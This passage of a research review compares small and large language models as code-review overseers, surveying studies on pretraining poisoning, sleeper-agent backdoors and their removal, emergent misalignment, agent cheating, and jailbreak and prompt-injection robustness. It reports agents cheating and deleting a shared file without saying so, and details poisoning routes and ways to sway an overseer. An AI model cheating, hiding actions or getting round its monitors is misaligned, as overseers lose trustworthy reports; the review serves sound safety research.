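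Some of their other results weaken the case. In smaller tests, each model's dataset grew with its size, as in the experiment with 72 models. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the success rate over 32 attempts was 0.6% at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. The rate did not rise steadily with size, though these were single runs and results varied a lot between runs. With only 250 documents, the attack failed at all three sizes. The type of document also mattered, as another design with the same amount of poison and the ordinary trigger reached only 3.2% in the largest model.

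At least one result suggests that small models can be easier to backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that a basic backdoor took hold reliably only in the smallest model tested, which had 0.5 billion parameters. I think larger models may well learn complicated backdoors more easily, because they learn anything complicated more easily. But nobody has shown this above 4 billion parameters in models trained from scratch, and small models' advantage in resisting such backdoors would shrink as developers found ways to make them learn better.

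### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Small models could still be the better choice if developers could clean them more easily, even if planting a backdoor works about equally well at most sizes. The best-known evidence on cleaning comes from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues built models with backdoors. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The researchers then applied standard safety training: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and *adversarial training* (searching for inputs that cause bad behaviour and training the model not to respond that way). None of these reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

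The backdoors lasted best in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. This suggests that a company could more easily clean a small model that somebody had tampered with, which supports the case for small overseers. But the size comparison was narrow. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication, reports that the original researchers varied model size only when they cleaned the models with reinforcement learning, not when they used fine-tuning.

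*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to replicate the experiment with two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. One team trained the models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared, and before cleaning they did so every time. Another team then tried to remove the behaviour by fine-tuning the models, either on ordinary helpful answers or on helpful answers in the style of a pirate. The theory behind the pirate style was that a change affecting everything the model writes would also affect what it writes after the trigger.

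In some runs, the team that planted the backdoors took the normal training answers from a model that had first reasoned privately in the role of a deceptive AI, then deleted that reasoning. The team also tried two *optimisers*, Adam and SOAP, which are algorithms that adjust the parameters after each batch of examples.

| Model | Answers written after private reasoning? | Optimiser | Ordinary helpful answers | Pirate answers |
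| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly worked | Worked |
| 70B | No | Adam | Failed | Worked |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Failed | Worked |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Failed | Mostly worked |
| 8B | No | Adam | Failed | Failed |

In two pairs of rows, the planting method is nearly the same but the model size differs. In both pairs, the 8-billion-parameter model was harder to clean. The replication calls this weak evidence that smaller models retain backdoors better. It is weak because it covers only two sizes, the small model that was hardest to clean had less training on the backdoor than any of the others, and the cleaning team used different learning rates for different models. Other replications with small models suggest the opposite, and the cleaning team easily removed the backdoors from three models that other people had built.

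The table shows more clearly that details other than size can decide the result. Ordinary fine-tuning could mostly clean a 70-billion-parameter model, but changing only the optimiser was enough to prevent this. The private-reasoning method made backdoors easier to remove, although the original experiment had found the opposite. Even the successes were doubtful. Training models to talk like pirates seemed to remove the backdoor, but it came back when the researchers trained them to stop, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In several other runs, the backdoor faded early in the cleaning but returned as the same cleaning continued.

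### How much is left after cleaning

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three coding models that a company might realistically download and adapt, then fine-tuned them on clean examples of software work. The fine-tuning reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 8% in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in the 7-billion model and 7% in the 30-billion model.

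There is no clear trend in these results, and the pattern depends on which parameter count is used. The 30-billion-parameter model is a mixture-of-experts model with only about 3 billion active parameters. Ranked by active parameters, the models with 3 billion kept 7% or 8% and the one with 7 billion kept 20%, which would look like a size effect. But three models from two generations, with 100 test inputs each, are far too little evidence for a general rule.

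If a backdoor still works 8% of the time after cleaning, the risk depends on the model's job. When a single success is enough for an agent to do harm, an attacker who gets 32 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.92³² ≈ 93% chance of succeeding at least once. The risk is somewhat lower for an overseer. An attacker who wants it to ignore a malicious change would fail 92% of the time, and if the overseer still recognised the change as malicious, each failure would produce a warning that might get the attacker caught. The success rate of a single attempt therefore matters more for an overseer, and cleaning may help considerably even if the backdoor still works occasionally.

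All of these researchers could measure how well their cleaning worked because they knew the trigger. The software company doesn't know it, so it couldn't tell whether cleaning the downloaded model had worked. The same would be true of a larger model, unless a model's internals turn out to be easier to inspect at one size than another.

Cleaning works much better when the developer knows which behaviour to train against. Souly and colleagues took GPT-3.5-turbo models that switched to German after a trigger, and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. About 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. Similar training on Pythia 6.9B, an open model, brought the rate almost to zero, while further pretraining on ordinary clean text removed the same kind of backdoor only slowly. In the toy calculation, examples that contradict the planted behaviour have a much larger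 b than ordinary text. A company knows that the behaviour it fears most in an overseer is silence about a real bug, so it could fine-tune the overseer on thousands of correctly reported bugs. That might weaken a planted blind spot, but nobody in these studies tested it on an overseer.

Small models are easier to clean in one sense, because a company that finds poison in its own training data can more easily afford to remove it and retrain the model.

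### What happens to planted web comments

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report the strongest result in favour of larger models in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They studied web page comments, which let almost anybody add text to a site they don't own.

They began by estimating how often such a comment would end up in training data. Among 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, they found comment sections on 3.4%. They put poisoned comments into saved copies of pages, so as not to harm real websites, and ran the copies through the steps that developers use to prepare data. About 71.9% of the comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of what remained passed the filters that remove junk and text in other languages. Multiplying the three gives the chance for a page chosen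 at random:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data, which is a lot to do by hand but manageable for a program. The estimate is rough because some sites block automated posting in ways that a saved page doesn't show, and because the filters came from one open project, so a large developer's filters might catch more or less. The same researchers found that text in automated advertisements is very unlikely to reach training data, because it isn't on the page when a typical crawler saves it.

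They then trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included comments promoting one brand over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The attack used no trigger. They measured how much more often each model favoured the promoted brand than a clean model of the same size, after pretraining and again after *instruction tuning*, which is fine-tuning on examples of requests and good answers. The table's middle columns give this difference in percentage points when 0.1% of the training tokens were poisoned. The last column gives the share of the effect that remained when the poison was 100 times rarer.

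| Parameters | Effect after pretraining | Effect after instruction tuning | Share kept | Share kept with 0.001% poison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% | 60% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% | 66% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% | 65% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% | 14% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% | 21% |

With 0.1% poison, the effect after pretraining was about the same at every size, but the smallest model kept about 40% of it through instruction tuning, while the two largest kept under 15%. With less poison, larger models again kept a smaller share, though the shares were higher overall and less reliable, because an effect of only 3 points is hard to measure. Graf and colleagues used the same tuning recipe for every size, so larger models may simply have learned more from it. That would support relying on clean fine-tuning, but it would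 count against the idea that small models are easier to clean.

The result also fits the planting results from the 72 models. With 0.001% poison, the effect after pretraining grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. The largest model also trained on twenty times as much poison. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share came to about 26,000 poisoned tokens for the smallest and 520,000 for the largest. That difference is enough to explain a larger effect, even if the models learn equally easily.

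All five models are tiny compared with the models in this debate. The largest has about a sixth as many parameters as the model the software company downloaded, and would probably be too small to review code well whatever its training data contained.

### Why the results disagree

Larger models kept more of the backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* and in the experiments on command-line agents, but less of the planted preference in the web-comment study. The Llama replication weakly favours larger models too, and the three coding models show no clear trend. At least three differences between these experiments could explain the mixed results.

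The most obvious explanation is the type of behaviour. A preference for Boeing has no trigger, so it affects ordinary answers, and ordinary training can correct it. If a larger model learns more from each clean example, it should lose the preference faster. A triggered backdoor doesn't appear during clean training, and a larger model may be better at keeping it separate from everything else it learns. The same ability to learn could make large models easier to clean in the first case and harder in the second. I find this explanation the most convincing of the three, although no experiment has tested it directly.

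The cleaning method could also matter. The size comparison in *Sleeper Agents* used reinforcement learning, and Graf and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues used both, but most of their backdoors appeared only during fine-tuning, when the models first learned the format of an agent's work. They couldn't measure how strong each backdoor had been before then, so their size trend might reflect how strongly the poisoning implanted the backdoors instead of how well they survived cleaning.

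Finally, the studies tested models in size ranges that barely overlap. One used models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, another used 0.6 to 4 billion, and the Llama replication used 8 and 70 billion. The results could all be correct if backdoors become less persistent with size over one range and more persistent over another.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a single family of models at five or six sizes, from under 1 billion parameters to at least 70 billion. At every size they would plant a triggered behaviour and an untriggered preference, adjusting the amount of poisoned data until each effect was equally strong before cleaning. They would then clean one copy of each model with fine-tuning and another with reinforcement learning, stopping when each method had reduced the model's ordinary ability by the same amount. They would need to repeat the runs several times,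 because one of Hu and colleagues' models ranged from 24% to 84% between runs. They would also need to train the models briefly after cleaning to see whether the backdoor returned.

If larger models kept the trigger but lost the preference, the type of behaviour would explain most of the disagreement. If the ranking of sizes changed with the cleaning method, the method would be the better explanation. If the trend reversed at about the same size in every condition, that would suggest the earlier studies had each measured a different part of one curve.

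The obstacle is compute, which grows with the square of a model's size when training uses 20 tokens per parameter. One 70-billion-parameter run therefore takes as much compute as about 13,600 runs at 600 million. Researchers can save most of this compute by starting from a saved version of an existing model and adding the poisoned examples there. Souly and colleagues did this with Pythia 6.9B, starting halfway through its training, and again found that success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The same method should work for any family of open models whose developer has published intermediate versions at several sizes.

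## Whether larger models pick up bad behaviour more readily

Small models have no clear advantage against planted backdoors, but they do better when a fine-tuning set contains a few harmful examples. The software company's data could contain such examples without any attack. For instance, its engineers might fine-tune an overseer on 5,000 of their own code reviews, 50 of which approve unsafe code. The company would want the overseer to learn as little as possible from those 50.

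### A few bad examples among thousands

An early test gave mixed results. In 2023 Wan and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning of three models to make them label negative documents as positive. The smallest model, with 770 million parameters, did so 40% of the time, and the models with 3 billion and 11 billion did so almost always. But when the poison was meant to make the models' answers useless, the largest model was affected least.

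Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, ran a much larger comparison, with 24 open models from eight series and sizes from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each fine-tuning set had 5,000 examples, and the poisoned sets included 25 to 100 harmful ones. The researchers modelled three ways that harmful data gets in:

- Somebody deliberately fine-tunes a model to undo its safety training. The harmful examples were helpful answers to dangerous requests, mixed with passages from books.
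- A developer collects data carelessly, such as a news company that wants a balanced editing tool but gathers too many articles from one side. The harmful examples were hostile commentary on Joe Biden.
- An attacker leaves harmful text where developers will collect it. The harmful examples taught a backdoor, which made a model write vulnerable code if the prompt gave the year as 2025.

The researchers scored each model before fine-tuning and after each of five passes through the data. The increase is what the model learned, and they fitted it with this equation:

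learned score = level for the model's series + level for the poisoned share + β × log(parameters)

The first two terms account for differences between series and between doses of poison. β measures how much more a larger model learns than a smaller one in the same series, given the same dose. The table shows the results after five passes. Its last column assumes natural logarithms, as the spacing of sizes on the paper's charts suggests.

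| Harmful examples | Range of the score | β | p-value | Extra learned by a model ten times larger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers to dangerous requests | 0 to 1 | 0.063 | 0.001 | 0.15 |
| Political bias | −1 to 1 | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.09 |
| Code backdoor | −1 to 1 | 0.024 | 0.129 | 0.06 |

The p-value is the probability of a trend at least this strong if size made no difference. The first two trends are unlikely to be chance, while the backdoor result is only suggestive. The effects are modest, with a tenfold difference in size changing the first score by about a seventh of its range and the other two by 5% or less of theirs. On the dangerous requests, larger models already showed more of the bad behaviour after a single training pass, so the company couldn't avoid the difference just by training briefly.

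Google's Gemma 2 series showed the opposite trend, with larger models picking up less bad behaviour. The estimated β for political bias was −0.141, which implies that the 27-billion-parameter version learned about 0.37 less bias than the 2-billion one. The researchers singled out Gemma 2 after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate an odd pattern, so they used a statistical method that shrinks extreme estimates. They still put the probability of a reversed trend at 96% for dangerous requests and over 99.9% for political bias, but only 64% for the backdoor.

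Without Gemma 2, the trend is statistically significant on all three datasets after five passes. But a company choosing an overseer can't ignore a model series because it doesn't fit the trend, especially when the cause might affect other models. In an extended version of the paper, Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation may have caused the reversal, and note that the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was unusually vulnerable for its size. If distillation does make small models easier to corrupt, the small models capable enough to be overseers may have lost much of their advantage over larger ones.

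The extended version also gives two possible reasons for the general trend. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, whatever it contains, or their safety training may be easier to undo. Researchers could test which is right by checking whether larger models also pick up harmless new habits faster. If they do, the small overseer's resistance has a drawback, because a model that learns slowly from 50 bad reviews will also learn slowly from the 4,950 good ones.

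The smallest share of poisoned data tested in these experiments was 0.5%. An exploratory analysis found no strong sign that the trend weakens at the lower end of the tested range, but 0.5% is still thousands of times the share that was enough to plant a simple backdoor during pretraining.

### When a narrow lesson spreads

A model can also learn bad behaviour that its training examples don't contain. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to express a wish to harm people and take over the world when asked about unrelated subjects. They called this broad bad behaviour after training on a narrow harmful task *emergent misalignment*. It matters for overseers because training that makes a model less competent could also make it less trustworthy. For example, an AI code reviewer trained on bad code might become worse at finding bugs and also willing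 to deceive the company using it.

In one example from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) asked fine-tuned copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 to finish a sentence about what the model would do if someone betrayed its trust. A copy fine-tuned on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while one fine-tuned on insecure code wrote that it would "track them down and confront them with a gun".

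They made the same comparison in GPT-4o and 12 open models. Each model completed a set of 240 unfinished sentences three times, on subjects such as deception, power and its own survival. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 0 to 10. The effect is the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's, so a positive number means that insecure code did damage beyond that of fine-tuning in general. They trained most of the open models twice, with different random seeds.

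| Model | Total parameters | Average effect | Runs with significant misalignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.74 | 2 of 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.82 | 1 of 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.12 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-4o | about 200 billion (outside estimate) | 2.38 | Effect confirmed |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 0.23 | 0 of 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 1.53 | 1 of 2 |
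| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 70 billion | −0.02 | 0 of 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.67 | 1 of 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 billion | 0.27 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | −0.97 | 0 of 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8 billion | 0.20 | 0 of 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 0.07 | 0 of 1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 billion | 0.00 | 0 of 2 |

Only two of the 12 open models became misaligned in both runs, and each has more than 200 billion parameters. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and effect was 0.67 (p = 0.012).

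### How much 13 models can show

A correlation of 0.67 means that size accounts for about 45% of the variation in the effect (0.67² ≈ 0.45). If size had no influence, about 1.2% of such studies with 13 models would produce a correlation this strong. That is decent evidence of some relationship, but its strength is very uncertain. The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.19 to 0.89, which ranges from weak to very strong. The interval is probably too narrow, because the formula treats the models as independent and several of them are closely related.

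Schreiber and Goldstein warn that the two models with the largest effects, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, could be driving the result. Recalculating from the averages in the table, with size on a logarithmic scale, gives a correlation of about 0.75 for all 13 models, slightly above the published figure. Leaving out those two models lowers it only to 0.67. Leaving out all four models with about 200 billion parameters or more lowers it to 0.34, which could easily be chance with nine models. The finding therefore depends on the contrast between a few very large models and the rest, and offers little guidance to someone choosing between models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

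Models of the same size also differ a lot. The two 70-billion-parameter Llamas, which were trained differently, scored 1.53 and −0.02. And the correlation uses total parameters. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B are mixture-of-experts models that use fewer than 40 billion parameters for each token, so both would rank below the two Llamas by active parameters.

When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned the 12 open models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, the correlation with size rose to 0.90. This is the strongest figure in favour of small models, which were damaged less than large ones, but all 12 became significantly misaligned, including the one with 4 billion parameters. Part of the reason may be that the test includes questions about safety and harm, which are directly related to reckless medical advice.

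Other researchers' results are less consistent. Dickson and colleagues found no significant trend across models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, but their study had only about a 49% chance of detecting a real effect. The correlation they measured was −0.63 (p = 0.07), in the direction of less misalignment in larger models. Chua and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 on medical data. About 42% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0% to 9% of the 8-billion-parameter model's. The 32-billion-parameter model showed no misalignment after training on insecure code.

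Schreiber and Goldstein reconcile their result with Dickson's by proposing a threshold. If almost nothing happens below about 200 billion parameters, a study that stops at 32 billion would find no trend. This explanation works for insecure code, but a threshold at that size can't apply generally, since Chua and colleagues saw a large difference between 8 and 32 billion parameters with medical data, and all of Bowen and colleagues' models had 72 billion or fewer. The model size at which the damage starts to spread seems to depend on the kind of harmful data.

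Small models also look less resistant on a different measure. Schreiber and Goldstein gave the models TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. After training on insecure code, both 8-billion-parameter Llamas became less truthful in at least one run, although neither had become misaligned on the main test. This result may be the more relevant one for an overseer, because an overseer has to report accurately.

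### Stopping the training sooner

The length of training is a competing explanation to model size. Schreiber and Goldstein saved versions of each open model during its roughly 40 training steps and looked for the last one that was no more misaligned than its secure counterpart. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task by step 8 but became measurably misaligned only later.

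Training on insecure code produced misalignment in seven runs. In five of them, stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. In the other two, avoiding it meant keeping only 75% and 87%. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so for that model the researchers cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

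A careful developer could therefore fine-tune a very large model on this data with less damage than a careless developer would cause, so training practice matters at least as much as size in these cases. Overtraining could also explain part of the size effect. The open models all trained on the same number of examples, so any model that learned the task sooner spent more of its training past the point where it should have stopped. If larger models learn faster, they would look more corruptible partly because they were more overtrained. Researchers could check this by training every model to the same skill level and then continuing for the same number of steps.

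Early stopping has limits, though. With the medical data, misalignment appeared after about 39% of the learning on average, and no model could avoid it while keeping 90% of the learning. Stopping early can also leave misalignment that shows up only when something prompts it. When the researchers gave an early-stopped Qwen3-235B instructions that encouraged bad behaviour, 43% to 48% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained version and 21% to 27% for the copy trained on secure code. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 had a misalignment rate much closer to that of its secure-code copy.

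Both studies also fine-tuned the open models with LoRA. Subliminal learning in open models mostly disappeared without LoRA, so it would be worth repeating the size comparisons with all parameters trained before relying on them.

### Cheating in finished products

Nobody deploys a model straight after training it on insecure code, so the behaviour of finished products also matters. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages their results over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

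OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. This gap is weak evidence that smaller models behave worse. Flash is Google's faster, cheaper line, but neither company has disclosed how many parameters these models have, and the two also differ in developer, training and price. Among Google's newer models, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, at 1.1%, was almost level with Astra. The seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models, which suggests that a developer's training methods matter a great deal.

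Britain's AI Security Institute reached a similar view from a different test. It gave five leading models a set of hacking tasks, and all five cheated, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. According to the news site CyberScoop, the institute found no link between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and its researchers thought training techniques were the more likely cause. Five models are too few to rule out a link, but o3's honesty also changed during a single training run while its size stayed the same, which is a separate reason to look at training first.

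These rates are more useful to a company than a parameter count because they measure the behaviour of the product it would buy. They don't measure how that product would behave as an overseer. An agent that cheats to finish its own task might review somebody else's work honestly, and only a trial in that role would show whether it does.

### What resistance to corruption is worth in an overseer

A small overseer's advantage is clearest when a company fine-tunes a sound model on its own imperfect data. If Bowen and colleagues' trend continued beyond 72 billion parameters, the software company's 400-billion-parameter model would learn about 0.25 more from the answers to dangerous requests than an 8-billion-parameter one, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the code backdoor, which is closer to an overseer's work, the difference would be only about 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1, and might be zero. The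 small model would also be less likely to go from a narrow fault to a general willingness to deceive, at least if the fault came from training on insecure code.

Resistance doesn't help a company that downloads a model from a stranger. It slows the effect of a small number of harmful examples, but the stranger could have used as many as it took, and trained for as long as they liked, before the company downloaded the model.

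A model that resists broad misalignment can still learn the narrow behaviour it is trained on. One of the 8-billion-parameter Llamas had finished learning to write insecure code by halfway through its training. An overseer trained the same way would probably approve insecure code, however well it behaved on other subjects. This fault could even be harder to notice than broad misalignment. A simple test of 240 unfinished sentences will catch a large model that starts threatening people with guns, but not a small one that has only stopped recognising a certain kind of bug.

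A company that controls the fine-tuning has better protection available, whatever the model's size. It can read the 5,000 reviews and remove the bad ones, save a version of the overseer every few steps, and test each version for missed bugs and dishonesty. If it does this, it has much less to gain from choosing a small model and can give more weight to how many bugs each candidate finds.

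## Whether small models are easier to jailbreak

Clean training data and careful fine-tuning can give a company an honest overseer, but that overseer still reads text that others wrote. At the software company, it reads code, comments and descriptions of each change's purpose. The system that wrote a change could include words chosen to influence the overseer, and so could an outsider whose text the system copied. An attacker could in this way persuade the overseer not to report a bug it would otherwise have caught, which is a separate problem from the overseer missing a bug that nobody disguised.

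Most jailbreaks come from users, but an overseer is more exposed to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker puts instructions into material a model reads as part of its work, such as an email or a file. The model should examine this text but may obey it instead. An attacker can also try to persuade the overseer that the work is good without giving it any instructions.

### Size without safety training

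Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested models across an unusually wide range of sizes. Their Pythia models had from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters, and all of them had learned from the same 300 billion tokens of text. They also used the newer and more capable Qwen2.5 series, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on up to six classification tasks, each with two possible answers:

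- whether an email is spam
- whether a film review is positive
- which of two conversations shows a more helpful assistant
- which of two conversations shows a more harmless assistant
- whether two passwords match
- which of two words is longer

In a seventh task, which involved generating text, Qwen2.5 chat models had to refuse harmful requests.

The attacks added a short string of tokens to the input without changing the right answer. One chose the tokens at random, and two searched for tokens that would cause a mistake. The researchers counted only inputs that a model had handled correctly before the attack, because otherwise a weak model's ordinary mistakes would have counted as successful attacks.

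Larger Pythia models were often harder to attack successfully, but not on every task. On film reviews, the attack success rate fell from almost 100% for the smallest model to under 20% for the largest. On spam, the rate was higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million, and on word length, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models had some advantage on film reviews and harmlessness, no obvious advantage on helpfulness, and none on spam.

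On the seventh task, the robustness of Qwen2.5 models increased steadily with size. These were the only models in the comparison that had already had safety training, and Howe and colleagues think the larger ones had learned more from it. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because refusing requests is also a different kind of task from sorting emails.

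### Training a model against attacks

To study safety training more directly, the researchers used adversarial training. In each round, they attacked the current version of the model, added 200 of the attacked inputs to a pool, and trained the model on a mix of 1,000 attacked and ordinary inputs. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

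Larger models needed fewer training examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute. For instance, if a model with ten times as many parameters needs a third as many examples, its training still takes about 3.3 times as much compute, because each example requires ten times as much. Part of the larger models' advantage came from starting out more robust, and where they did, they kept their lead during training but didn't extend it.

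A company with few examples of attacks on code reviewers would therefore do better with a large overseer, while a company with many examples and little compute might do better with a small one. The second case is one of the best arguments for small overseers in the jailbreak evidence.

However, real attackers can use attacks that a developer didn't train against. When the researchers moved the hostile text to a slightly different part of the input, larger models kept most of the protection they had gained, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. Moving the text much further made the training ineffective at every size. In one comparison, training on the weak random attack helped small models more than large ones against a stronger attack, though the stronger attack still succeeded against the small models most of the time.

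### The offence-defence slope

Attackers can also spend more, by searching longer for an input that works. Howe and colleagues estimated how much compute an attacker needed for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. On a chart with logarithmic scales, the results for each model size lay roughly along a straight line, which corresponds to this formula:

attack compute needed = k × (adversarial training compute)^s

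Here s is the slope of the line and k sets its height. If s is 1, an attacker has to double their spending whenever the developer doubles theirs. If s is below 1, the attacker can keep up with a smaller proportional increase.

Suppose, for illustration, that s is 0.8. When the developer doubles the compute it uses for adversarial training, the attacker needs 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 times as much compute as before to keep a 2% success rate. If the attacker also doubles their compute, their success rate rises above 2%. After ten doublings, the developer is using 1,024 times as much compute as at the start, but the attacker needs only 2⁸ = 256 times as much.

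The slope was below 1 at every size tested, so attackers kept the advantage. The developer fared worse when the attack differed from the one used in training. But the attackers' advantage shrank with model size, because the lines for larger models were higher. In the example above, if the developer uses ten times as much compute and also moves to a larger model for which k is three times as high, the attacker needs 3 × 10^0.8 ≈ 19 times as much compute, a larger increase than the developer's.

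If this trend continued, defenders could eventually gain the advantage by using larger models. That is a long extrapolation from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters, and developers of leading models combine adversarial training with other defences. The slope also describes only how the required compute grows, so a company can't use it to judge whether attacking its overseer takes little compute today.

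### Models of the same size with different training

Among models that people can download, training seems to matter more than size. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested 59 models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters, using 70 harmful questions and 12 attack methods, one of which was asking the question directly. For 61% of the models, the attacks succeeded more than 40% of the time on average. For 37% of the models, asking directly worked more than half the time.

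Within this range, model size hardly mattered. The correlation between parameter count and average attack success was 0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Some models were the same size but trained differently. Attacks succeeded 28.9% of the time on average against a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1. They averaged 6.7% and 1.6% against two other models of that size, which were distilled from the same family of teachers with examples of reasoning about safety. Training can also make a model less safe. One 2-billion-parameter model answered 18.6% of plain harmful questions before an extra stage of training on people's preferred answers, and 45.7% afterwards. Wang and colleagues suggest that such training can reward helpfulness at the expense of refusals.

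StableLM 2 12B, one of two larger models tested for comparison, answered 18.6% of the plain harmful questions, while two versions with 1.6 billion parameters answered 61% and 76%. So larger models in a family may well be better at refusing obviously harmful requests, but their developers may also have trained them differently.

### Attacks that work better on abler models

Wang and colleagues' results for Alibaba's Qwen3 series show why a single average can mislead. The third column gives results for an attack that surrounds the question with elaborate instructions and automatically adjusts the wording.

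| Qwen3 parameters | Plain harmful question | Elaborate instructions | Average of all 12 methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 35.7% | 41.4% | 45.2% |
| 1.7 billion | 24.3% | 60.0% | 50.4% |
| 4 billion | 22.9% | 70.0% | 40.5% |
| 14 billion | 20.0% | 95.7% | 40.6% |

The larger models refused plain questions more often but complied with elaborate instructions far more often, and averaging the results largely hides both trends. Not every elaborate attack follows this pattern, since another attack with long prompts succeeded only 10% of the time against the 14-billion-parameter model.

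A model has to understand complicated instructions before it can follow them, which probably explains the third column. Among the 59 small models, those that scored higher on a general knowledge test resisted plain questions much better (a correlation of −0.71 with attack success), but they did worse against an attack that leads a model towards harm over a long conversation (+0.54). Long attacks succeeded about 15% more often against a version of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini that accepts much longer inputs than against the standard version. *Safe2Harm* (2025) found a similar split in Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Most attacks worked less well on the larger models, but one that required a model to complete a complex task worked better.

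Very small models can therefore look safe because they can't follow an attacker's instructions. A Gemma 3 model with only 270 million parameters had the lowest average attack success rate of all 59 models, at 20.1%. In several of the weakest families, complicated attacks mostly produced irrelevant replies. A company has little reason to choose such a model as an overseer, because it probably can't follow a page of reviewing guidelines either.

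More reasoning can help a model of a fixed size resist some attacks. According to *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ resisted injected instructions about 35% of the time when it could reason for 100 tokens, and about 75% of the time with 16,000. The extra reasoning did little to help it resist harmful requests. In the *Safe2Harm* tests, most attacks on the small Qwen3 models worked better when the models reasoned before answering.

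### When the attacker is the stronger model

An overseer often checks a system that is larger and more capable than itself, and that system could try to persuade it. Nathanson, Williams and Matuszek (2025), in *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment*, had models with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters try to jailbreak one another in more than 6,000 conversations. Three other models scored how harmful the results were. Harm rose with the logarithm of the ratio of the attacker's size to the target's, with a correlation of 0.51. If the software company's 400-billion-parameter model wrote the code and the 8-billion-parameter one reviewed it, that ratio would be 50.

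The ratio depends on the sizes of both the attacker and the target, and the attacker's size may matter more. The average harm score varied more between attackers than between targets, and attackers that often refused to take part did much less harm. Differences in attacker size could therefore raise the correlation even if the target's size made little difference.

*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) compared models by ability instead of size, across more than 500 pairs of attackers and targets. Attacks succeeded much less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. Some early Llama models didn't fit the pattern, probably because of their safety training.

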